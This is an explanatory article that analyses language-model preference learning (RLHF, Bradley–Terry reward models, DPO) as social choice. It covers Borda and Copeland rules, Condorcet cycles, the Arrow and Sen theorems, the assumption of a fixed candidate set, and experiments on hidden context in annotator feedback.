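# Preference learning for language models as social choice, and the assumption of a fixed set of candidate responses

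## How is preference learning a kind of voting?

Preference learning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to fit people's judgements of its responses. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, including false, abusive or useless text, and nobody has fully specified the answers people would prefer. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers, so developers collect many such choices and train the model on them.

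When the people choosing disagree, training has to turn their choices into the behaviour of one model. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision, as a voting rule does. Since about 2023, a growing group of researchers has used it to analyse the training of language models.

### The training pipeline

The classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The system is old, but the paper documents each step and who the annotators were, which matters for interpreting preference learning as voting.

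The developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers that people have written. The result is the base policy, where a policy is a model's probability distribution over responses for each prompt. Here π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the base policy.

Next they sample several responses to each prompt and ask annotators to compare them. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the responses came from base policies, and some came from later versions of the model in training.

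The developers then fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives a numerical score to response y to prompt x. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here P(y ≻ y′) is the preference probability, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To find the scores, the developers maximise the likelihood of the observed choices, which amounts to minimising this loss:

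L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

The response y⁺ is the one the annotator preferred, y⁻ is the other, and E is the average over the dataset. A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum if the preferred response scores two points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. If 70% of the comparisons between two responses favour the first, and nothing else constrains the scores, the best fit gives the first a score ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the second.

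Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The developers train the policy to produce responses with high scores, minus a penalty for leaving the base policy:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

The prompts x come from a training set and the responses y from π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they coincide, and β sets the weight of the penalty. (Some authors write the weight as 1/β, among them Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty.) The penalty has two purposes, according to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring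 answers. The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

A smaller β makes training amplify the majority's preference more. For the two responses that split annotators 70 to 30, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by 2.3 when β = 1, and by about 4,800 when β = 0.1. With the smaller β, a fairly ordinary majority can almost eliminate the second response.

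Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r gives β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so developers can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

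### Voters, alternatives and rules

A voting problem consists of voters, alternatives and each voter's ranking of the alternatives. A voting rule turns these rankings into a collective result. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* distinguishes rules that return a single winner from rules that return a ranking of all the alternatives. Reward learning resembles the second kind, but it also gives each alternative a numerical score. An axiom is a condition that one might require a rule to satisfy for every possible set of votes. Voting and preference learning correspond roughly as follows.

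| Voting | Preference learning |
|---|---|
| Voter | Annotator |
| Alternative | Response to a given prompt |
| Ranking | An annotator's comparisons, usually of a few responses |
| Voting rule | The procedure that turns comparisons into scores, such as the Bradley–Terry fit |
| Result | The scores, and then the policy that maximises them |
| Axiom | A condition on the scores, such as unanimity: if every annotator prefers y to y′, then y scores higher |

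Preference learning is an imperfect match for voting. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that every voter in a textbook election ranks the same short list, while each annotator sees only a small sample of responses and no annotator sees most of the possible ones. An election also ends with a winner, whereas a reward model must score new responses written after the annotators finished.

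It is also not obvious who the voters are. The contractors who made the choices for InstructGPT were the only group that did anything like voting, but two other groups also shaped the result. Ouyang and colleagues observe that OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases, and that OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts.

The main concepts of voting theory fit into one example, which comes from Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. Let 23 annotators rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt:

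| Number of annotators | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Here more than half of the annotators prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8). These majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, even though each annotator's own ranking is consistent.

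A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. A cycle like this one has no Condorcet winner, but a change in one annotator's ranking can create one. If one of the four annotators who rank C first and A second moves B up to second place, B beats A by 12 to 11 and still beats C by 13 to 10.

The comparison distribution gives the probability that each response comes up for comparison. A response's Borda score is the probability that an annotator prefers it to a response drawn at random from that distribution. Suppose each response is compared with the other two equally often. On the original rankings, A then wins 20 of its 46 individual comparisons, B wins 24 and C wins 25, so their Borda scores are 0.43, 0.52 and 0.54. C has the highest score, although a majority prefers B to C.

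Other respectable rules produce different winners from the same 23 rankings. Instant runoff removes the response with the fewest first places, which is C with six. A then beats B by 12 to 11, because four of those six annotators prefer A to B. In a case like this, ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, A over B, which leaves B first. Under idealised conditions, Bradley–Terry training orders responses by Borda score, so it would favour C.

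Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, the only voting rule that can meet four conditions together is a dictatorship, in which the result always follows one fixed voter. The rule must accept any rankings, return a complete and consistent collective ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and order any two alternatives by looking only at how people rank those two. Conitzer and colleagues report that the usual way to avoid dictatorship is to relax the last condition. The order of two responses can then depend on which other responses are on the list.

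### Estimation or aggregation

How much of this applies to a language model depends on why its annotators disagree. In the earlier example, they split 70 to 30 between two responses. The first response may be better by a standard that everyone shares, and the 30% of judgements against it may be mistakes. The score is then an estimate of quality, and more data will improve it. Alternatively, 30% of the annotators may want something different. There is then no common quality to estimate, and fitting the scores means weighing one group's wishes against another's. The loss and the 0.85 gap between the scores are the same in both cases.

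The estimation reading goes back more than two centuries in voting theory. The marquis de Condorcet proposed that each vote is a noisy estimate of a true ranking, and that a voting rule should find the ranking most likely to have produced the votes. In his model, as described in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021), each voter picks the objectively better of two alternatives with the same probability, above one half, and judges each pair independently of the others. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which common rules can be justified this way under some model of independent errors, and found that only some can.

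There is also some evidence that annotators share a standard. Ouyang and colleagues divided theirs into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the 72.4% for the groups in the training data. Some of this shared standard probably came from OpenAI, which picked the contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers and gave them detailed instructions. But selection cannot fully explain the agreement, because a second set of contractors, hired from the same vendors without the screening test, agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the main team's 73%.

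Agreement rates cannot distinguish mistakes from sincere disagreement, though. If all annotators share one standard but misjudge it 16% of the time, independently of each other, two of them will agree on about 73% of pairs. Two annotators drawn at random will also agree about 73% of the time if nobody makes mistakes but 16% of people sincerely hold the minority view on each pair. Asking the same person the same question twice would help, since mistakes should vary more than convictions. However, most of the InstructGPT comparisons have a label from only one contractor, because of cost.

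Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example in which the estimation reading fails because the minority's votes are not errors. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, say 80% of them from high-income families. The assistant can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers would rather read about something else, so training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, but the low-income students lose information they may need to afford college.

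Siththaranjan and colleagues use the general term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model does not receive as input. This includes the annotator's identity and random error, so the same mathematics covers both. It also includes which instruction the annotator was following, when a dataset mixes several. In one Anthropic dataset, for example, some comparisons are about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. The conflict there would remain even if all the annotators had identical values, because the two criteria act like two blocs of voters.

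Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) take a sensible middle position in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*. They accept that fitting one model to many people's pooled answers can improve statistical accuracy, but they want to know whether the fitted model also behaves acceptably as a voting rule. In one of their examples, researchers fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to online workers' choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Noothigattu and colleagues call such pooling a "leap of faith", because the model was originally motivated by one person with an imprecise sense of what things are worth to them. In a food charity project they also discuss, researchers instead fitted a separate model to each stakeholder and then combined the models' predictions by a Borda vote.

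Estimation seems the right description when the prompt asks for a sum or a line of code, and an annotator who disagrees with the others has most likely made a mistake. It is hard to say what annotators would be estimating when the prompt asks for a joke, personal advice or an answer to a political question. Ordinary training data contains both kinds of prompt, and the same loss applies to all of them. The difference between estimation and voting matters most when someone proposes to change how much weight each annotator gets. If the goal is estimation, more accurate annotators should get more weight. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group, which only makes full sense if the annotators are voters with something at stake.

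### A short history

Statistical and axiomatic research on voting developed in parallel until 2014, when, according to Noothigattu and colleagues, a conference paper brought them together. Their own 2020 paper tested maximum-likelihood fitting against four axioms, using the family of models that includes Bradley–Terry. For a large class of these models, the fit satisfies monotonicity, which requires that an extra win for a response never lowers its standing, and a version of unanimity. It fails the other two axioms: it can overrule a consistent majority ranking, and merging two datasets that agree on an order can reverse that order. This research turned to language models in December 2023, when Siththaranjan and colleagues connected RLHF with Borda's rule and a workshop in Berkeley led to the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues. In 2024 Dai and Fleisig compared voting with RLHF point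 by point, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treated fitting a reward function as preference aggregation and judged it by axioms. A June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues brings this work together. It lists generalisation as one of the features that set alignment apart from ordinary elections, because the space of possible responses is "generated and effectively unbounded", yet most of the theorems it collects assume one fixed prompt and a finite list of candidates.

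## What does the fixed candidate set assume?

Most theorems about preference learning begin in the same way. The analyst picks a prompt x and a finite set of responses to it, Y_x = {y₁, …, y_m}. Annotators have preferences over the members of Y_x, and a rule turns these preferences into a score for each member, or into a probability of giving it as the answer. This looks like a single assumption, but it bundles together four claims:

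- The set is finite.
- The analyst can list its members before anyone votes.
- The set is exogenous, meaning that neither the aggregation rule nor the model in training affects which responses belong to it.
- The analyst knows the preference probability P(y ≻ y′) for every pair in the set.

One of these claims can fail while the others hold. A set of four responses is finite and easy to list, and annotators can compare all six pairs. But the set is not exogenous if the model being trained wrote the responses, as it did for some of the InstructGPT data.

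### What each claim contributes to a proof

Finiteness guarantees a maximum. Among finitely many scores, one is always the highest (or several tie), whereas an infinite set may have no best member. If the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on have scores 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, each response has a better one after it. Finiteness also makes a plain average possible, such as the one that Siththaranjan and colleagues use for the Borda score on a finite set A:

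BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ P(a ≻ b), summed over all b in A

No distribution gives infinitely many responses the same positive probability, so the average over an infinite set is undefined until someone chooses a comparison distribution.

Even with a finite candidate set, best-fitting scores may not exist. If every annotator prefers a to b, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is a's score minus b's. The loss keeps falling as g grows, so it has no minimum. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which guarantees a unique minimum. With just these two responses and λ = 0.1, the gap at the minimum is about 2.1.

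If the responses can be listed, the analyst can give each one a separate score as a free parameter instead of calculating the score from the text. The analyst can also check an axiom such as unanimity pair by pair.

Exogeneity makes the result depend only on people's preferences and the rule. A researcher can apply two rules to the same list and attribute any difference in the results to the rules. Without exogeneity, the scores shape the model, the model writes the next list, and that list affects the scores. A proof would have to show that this loop converges, and even then the result might depend on where it started. In the example with 23 annotators, B has a higher Borda score than A when C is on the list, but A beats B by 12 to 11 when C is absent. The order of A and B can therefore depend on whether the model writes C.

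Complete knowledge of the pairs determines the scores. Suppose instead that annotators compare responses about cats with each other and responses about dogs with each other, but never a cat response with a dog response. Adding 10 to the score of every cat response leaves the loss unchanged, so the data cannot show which group is better. Researchers assume complete knowledge in stronger and weaker forms. Siththaranjan and colleagues need only the population's preference probabilities, in the limit of infinite data. Ge and colleagues assume that every annotator ranks every candidate, although they regard this as a simplification for presentation, not a fundamental limitation.

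### Finite does not mean listable

A deployed language model has a finite set of possible responses, because it writes tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary and has a length limit. But the set is too large for anyone to list, let alone for people to compare every pair. With 100,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens make sense at each position, 10¹⁰⁰ strings remain, which form about 5 × 10¹⁹⁹ pairs.

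A proof that needs only a finite candidate set therefore applies to the whole space of responses, but it may establish very little. If the Borda score averages uniformly over all 10⁵⁰⁰ strings, and annotators prefer each of the 10¹⁰⁰ sensible strings to all the gibberish, then every sensible string scores within about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of 1. An excellent answer and a mediocre one would be practically tied, because almost all the strings they are compared with are nonsense. The Borda score is informative only when those strings are mostly sensible, which means that someone or something has already selected them.

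It therefore matters little whether an analyst treats the space of responses as enormous or infinite. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, let the alternatives be all the points of a d-dimensional space, where a point stands for a text's embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent it. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, combine an infinite space of possible alternatives with a finite subset that annotators see, and assume that the data includes every pair in the subset at least once.

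### What counts as an alternative?

The candidates are usually responses to a single prompt, which are also what annotators choose between. Each prompt then has its own election. This keeps the theory simple, but a result about one prompt implies nothing about other prompts.

Dai and Fleisig instead treat each combination of a prompt and a response as an alternative, because developers want one reward function that can score any response to any prompt. Any two combinations must then be comparable, even a good limerick and a good answer about tax. Annotators do not normally compare responses to different prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine how such responses rank against each other either, since adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Under this definition, ordinary preference data always lacks a large share of the pairs.

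Procaccia and colleagues mention both of these definitions and a third possible one, in which the alternative is the language model that generated the answer. A vote for an answer then counts as a vote for that model. This makes the assumption much more realistic, since a developer with six models has only 15 pairs to compare. However, a preference between two models is an average over prompts and over the answers sampled from each model, so a different mix of prompts can reverse it.

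Conitzer and colleagues consider treating every possible setting of a network's parameters as an alternative, but dismiss this as "conceptually intractable". Each setting determines a policy, so people would in effect be voting on complete models. They also consider letting all possible responses be alternatives, with annotators writing the response they would like to see. This removes the need for a list, but a written response shows only roughly what the annotator's first choice would be and doesn't show how they would rank the other responses.

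Their last suggestion is a probability distribution over responses. Language models already choose their answers at random, and on a controversial question any single answer will leave out some relevant considerations. Even two responses allow infinitely many distributions, one for each probability p of giving the first response, but this causes little difficulty because the share of annotators who prefer each response is enough to compare any two distributions. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the first response, and compare two distributions by drawing one response from each and taking the difference between the shares of people who prefer each one. On average, a distribution with probability p beats one with probability q by 0.4(p − q). Conitzer and colleagues note that a rule can select different kinds of objects from the ones people compare, so annotators can keep judging individual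 responses while the rule returns a distribution.

### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied two classical impossibility theorems directly to RLHF. His alternatives are segments of conversation, each a sequence of prompts and responses, and he assumes that every annotator ranks all the segments in a given set. This makes the annotators ordinary voters, so the theorems hold for them.

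One is Arrow's theorem that only a dictatorship can meet all of his conditions. The theorem requires that the rule accept any combination of rankings, which Mishra's list of axioms omits. Mishra concludes that no voting rule is uniquely right for training a model democratically, and that developers should disclose the rule they use. The case for disclosure doesn't really depend on Arrow's theorem, since it is enough that different rules can pick different winners from the same votes.

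The other theorem, which Amartya Sen proved in 1970, is about individual rights. A choice rule takes people's rankings and returns one or more acceptable alternatives. Sen asked for three conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- If everyone prefers y to y′, the rule does not choose y′.
- At least two people each have a pair of alternatives over which they alone decide. If y and y′ are someone's pair and that person prefers y, the rule does not choose y′.

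No rule satisfies all three. Mishra's illustration uses three outputs about a political party: (1) it is fascist, (2) it is not fascist, and (3) the matter is complicated. The rankings he gives, 3-1-2 for one annotator and 2-3-1 for the other, do not produce a conflict, because output 2 is acceptable under every condition. The example works if the second annotator's ranking is 1-2-3 instead. The first annotator gets to decide between outputs 1 and 3 and prefers 3, which eliminates output 1. The second gets to decide between outputs 2 and 3 and prefers 2, which eliminates output 3. Both prefer 1 to 2, which eliminates output 2, so no output is left.

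Mishra infers that democratic RLHF cannot respect the private ethical preferences of more than one person, and he recommends building models for particular groups and tasks instead of one model for everybody. He also writes that any system trained with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension". Neither theorem supports a claim this strong, because both show only that each rule fails for some possible combination of rankings, and the annotators' actual rankings may not form such a combination.

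Sen's rights are also hard to apply to a language model. He had in mind choices like the colour of one's own walls, where the two alternatives differ only in something private to one person. If everyone receives the same response, such pairs are hard to find. If each user received a separate response, each could control their own, and Sen's conflict would arise only if people also cared about what the model told others. This somewhat supports Mishra's recommendation, but not the claim that alignment with many users is impossible.

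Dai and Fleisig cite Mishra's paper as a direct application of voting axioms to RLHF. They argue that the classical results need adjusting before they apply, but do not rebut his theorems one by one. They say elections and preference learning differ in almost every part, not only in the number of candidates and the kind of result. An election has a fixed set of voters, whereas the annotators in preference learning may not represent the wider population, and nothing guarantees which annotators will judge which responses. Theorists assess an election by axioms or by the welfare its winner produces, while developers assess a reward model by its accuracy on all possible prompts and responses, or by the quality of the policy they train with it.

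Some of these differences don't weaken the theorems. Arrow's theorem still applies to a larger space of responses, because the conflict it describes needs only three responses that people can rank in any order. It also still applies when a reward model returns scores, since, as Ge and colleagues point out, sorting the responses by score gives a ranking.

The structure of the response space matters more. In Dai and Fleisig's model, a response is a point a in a d-dimensional space, and annotator i values it at ⟨θᵢ, a⟩, a weighted sum of its features with weights θᵢ. If b lies halfway between a and c, its value is the average of theirs. Apart from ties, only two of the six possible rankings can then occur, a-b-c and c-b-a, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. But Hollender and Kraiczy observe that if three responses do not lie on one line, a linear reward can produce any differences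 between their scores. All six rankings are then possible, so Arrow's conflict arises again.

A reward model that generalises also has to violate Arrow's condition that the order of two responses depend only on how people rank those two. Reward models are trained to order responses that nobody has compared, which they do using people's judgements of other responses. Dai and Fleisig argue more generally that which axioms are desirable depends on the decision at hand. They reject as naive the idea that Arrow's theorem makes direct public input unworkable.

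### Why researchers make the assumption

The main defence of the fixed candidate set is that it isolates aggregation from the rest of training. Halpern and colleagues explain that the effects of the aggregation rule are normally obscured by two practical constraints. The learner has only a sparse sample of comparisons, and it must fit one function to many different prompts and responses. They remove both constraints by assuming that the preference probabilities are known and that each response's score can be set independently. Any strange result must then come from the rule. In the 23-annotator example, neither more data nor a larger reward model would stop C from coming first.

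Failures carry over to realistic settings more easily than guarantees do. If a rule fails on three responses with perfect information, it cannot be guaranteed to work in any larger setting that includes this case. A guarantee proved for a fixed list of responses covers only that list and the conditions of the proof. For example, Bradley–Terry training satisfies unanimity when each response can receive any score, but Ge and colleagues show that it can violate unanimity when the reward must be a linear function of the response's features. Even failures carry over imperfectly, because a counterexample may need a combination of responses and preferences that rarely occurs in practice.

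In some designs, the assumption is almost literally true. Conitzer and colleagues suggest holding a simulated election each time a user sends a prompt. A pretrained model writes k responses, a second model predicts how a representative set of people would rate each one, and the system returns the winner. The list is short, the predicted ratings cover every response on it, and the votes do not change what the first model writes next. Theorems about fixed candidate sets therefore apply directly to this election, but they cannot show that the k responses are good.

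The table below shows which of the four claims the main analyses keep. Gölz and colleagues studied how much welfare a policy can lose when developers see only comparisons, and Halpern and colleagues restate those results for a finite set with known preference probabilities. A maximal lottery is a distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin. Developers use Nash learning from human feedback to find a policy with the same property, and in the open-ended case they train the policy against responses from its own successive versions. In generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, a language model writes new alternatives as the decision proceeds. Dai and Fleisig cite it as work that relaxes the assumption of fixed and finite alternatives.

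The assumption researchers drop least often is exogeneity, which means that the comparisons come from outside the model being trained. Procaccia and colleagues study what happens when a list gains near-duplicates, and Hollender and Kraiczy extend unanimity to points that are not on any list, but both still assume exogeneity.

| Analysis | Finite? | Listed in advance? | Exogenous? | All pairs known? |
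|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes, from full rankings |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with infinite data |
| Ge and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from full rankings |
| Procaccia and colleagues | Only the observed subset | Only the observed subset | Yes | Within the observed subset |
| Gölz and colleagues, as restated by Halpern and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as probabilities |
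| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as probabilities |
| Nash learning, open-ended case | Not required | No | No | No, a preference model predicts them |
| Hollender and Kraiczy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Generative social choice | No | No | No | No |

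## Which voting rule does standard reward learning apply?

Under idealised conditions, fitting Bradley–Terry scores to people's comparisons ranks the responses by their Borda scores. A response's rank depends on how often people prefer it, on average, to responses drawn from the comparison distribution. A response that a majority prefers to each alternative can therefore rank second.

### The theorem and its proof

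Fix a prompt, and let D(z) be the probability that the comparison distribution produces response z. Developers draw two responses independently from D and ask a random annotator to choose. The Borda score of y is

B(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z), summed over all z

where a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie, with probability one half. The theorem, in the form that Halpern and colleagues give, assumes that the preference probabilities are known for all pairs and that each response can receive any score. If finite scores r minimise the expected Bradley–Terry loss, then r(y) > r(y′) exactly when B(y) > B(y′), for any two responses that D can produce.

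The proof has two steps. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero. For the score of y, this condition is

D(y) · Σ D(z) · [ σ( r(y) − r(z) ) − P(y ≻ z) ] = 0

Dividing by D(y) and rearranging gives

B(y) = Σ D(z) · σ( r(y) − r(z) )

The left side is the rate at which y actually beats a random draw, and the right side is the rate the fitted scores predict. The fitted scores therefore match every response's average win rate, even when they mispredict individual pairs.

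The other step is monotonicity. Let f(t) = Σ D(z) · σ( t − r(z) ), the predicted win rate of a response with score t. Since σ is strictly increasing, so is f. By the equation above, B(y) = f(r(y)) for every response, so a response with a higher score also has a higher Borda score.

This step works because f is the same for every response. If developers mostly compared long responses with long ones and short with short, each response would have its own mix of opponents and its own f, so the fitted order might not match the order of the win rates.

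Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version for uniformly drawn pairs that includes their penalty on large scores. The penalty adds the same increasing term to f for every response, so the argument still holds. But with unequal sampling, the extra term is λ·r(y)/D(y), which pulls the scores of rare responses more strongly towards zero and can change the order.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the average win rates to Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, Ford did so independently, and Daniels and Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the preference probabilities came from a Bradley–Terry model, so that there were true scores to estimate. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson and colleagues with the statement closest to the theorem above, and Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating it for RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues also mention similar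 results by Rajkumar and Agarwal from 2014.

### Red, blue and green

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third.

Three of the five voters rank blue first, so blue beats both red and green by 3 to 2 and is the Condorcet winner. But all five prefer red to green, so red has 7 individual wins in total, compared with 6 for blue and 2 for green. If the three colours come up equally often, Bradley–Terry training puts red first.

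Solving the equations for this case gives red a score 0.31 higher than blue and 1.55 higher than green. These scores predict every pair badly:

| Pair | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |

The averages still match exactly, with red winning 70% of its comparisons with the other two colours in both columns and blue winning 60%. No set of scores can reproduce all three shares, so the fit lowers red's very high share against green and raises its share against blue enough to predict a win.

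How much green matters depends on how often it comes up. Let p be the probability of drawing green. Against green, red wins 100% of the time and blue 60%, which is an advantage of 0.4 for red. Against either of the other colours, blue has an advantage of 0.1: it beats red 60% of the time while red ties with itself, and it ties with itself while red beats it 40% of the time. So

B(red) − B(blue) = 0.4p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.1

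Red wins only if p, green's share of the draws, is greater than 0.2. If green makes up a tenth of the draws, blue leads by 0.05, and if it makes up a third, red leads by about 0.07. Green is never a sensible answer, because all five people prefer red to it, but drawing it more often can change the winner from blue to red even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard red's victory as a defect and propose replacing standard training with maximal lotteries, which would choose blue. But there is a case for red, since nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, but also mention the classic complaint that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

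In this example, the rankings of green contain some information about how much two people dislike blue. But the weight this information gets is hard to defend, because it comes from the sampling frequency and not from anything about the people.

Borda also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Suppose sampling is equal and two of the three people who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red. Red's total falls from 7 to 5, green's rises to 4 and blue's stays at 6, so blue wins instead of red.

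### Averages of ranks and averages of utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also interpret the Borda score as a response's average percentile rank across annotators. Its percentile rank for each annotator is the share of the sampled responses it beats, counting ties as half. The score therefore ignores how much better one response is than the next. This is why the low-income students in the college admissions example lose out. Information about the grant matters a great deal to them, but it can rise no higher than the top of their ranking.

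If each response's utility varies around its mean in the same way, independently of the others, then under mild conditions on that variation the Borda order matches the order of average utility. These assumptions fit random error fairly well, but not a response that some people need and others find slightly annoying.

The Borda winner can differ from both the response with the highest average utility and the one that majorities prefer. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, 60% of people get a utility of 10 from response a and the rest get 0, 90% get 3 from response b and the rest get 1, and everybody gets 2 from response c. Response a has the highest average utility, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But b has the highest Borda score, 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because 90% of people prefer it to c.

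More comparisons cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose people split evenly between a and b. Those who prefer b might gain 3 units of utility from getting b instead of a while the others lose 1, or they might gain 1 while the others lose 3. The comparisons are identical in both cases, but b has the higher average utility only in the first. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that developers should not treat learned scores as expected utilities.

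### Experiments with hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues first checked the theory on artificial data. Each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8 the utility is a. From 0.8 upwards a hidden coin flip makes it either 2a or zero, so the average utility is a everywhere and the best alternative is 1. The Borda score, however, is a + 0.1 below 0.8 and (a + 0.1)/2 from 0.8 upwards, so the alternative 1 scores only 0.55, the same as the alternative 0.45. The scores from standard training closely matched the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

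Their other experiment used Anthropic's dataset, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The hidden context is the criterion the annotator applied. In the original data, a model could predict the criterion from the prompt, since most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time, similar to the agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators.

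They then trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained a safe response and a harmful one. They also measured how often the reward models agreed with human judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

Besides standard training, they tried their own method, distributional preference learning, which gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. One version learns a mean μ and a variance s² for each response, and sets the probability of preferring a to b to Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version learns probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context affects the response's score. A cautious developer can rank responses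 by a low quantile, here the 1% quantile, so that a response ranks high only if it does well under nearly every hidden context.

| Labels and method | Harmful response scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Both, mean and variance, bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
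| Both, ten scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, ten scores, bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The method detected the mixture of criteria. In the version with means and variances, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined data. The version with ten scores showed the same pattern at lower levels (63%, 53% and 41%).

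The caution, rather than the distributions themselves, produced the improvement on jailbreaks. When they ranked responses by mean score, both versions put the harmful response first more often than the standard model did. In the best result, mistakes fell from 47 pairs to 25, while helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower than with standard training. This is encouraging, but the experiment only scored existing responses, and training a language model against the cautious scores might lead it to different mistakes. The experiment also tests the Borda theorem less directly than the artificial data does, since other ways of averaging the two criteria could produce similar numbers.

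### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Developers sometimes ask several annotators about the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects do this, treating the minority's votes as noise.

This step changes every preference probability above one half to 1 and every one below to 0. With equal sampling, the Borda score then counts the rivals that a response beats by a majority. The Copeland rule ranks responses by this number. Blue beats two colours, red beats one and green beats none, so the order is blue, red, green. How often green comes up no longer matters, as long as every pair comes up sometimes.

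The proof now needs the penalty on large scores, because Blue never loses a comparison and no finite scores would minimise the loss without it. The penalty preserves the order of the scores when every pair is compared equally often.

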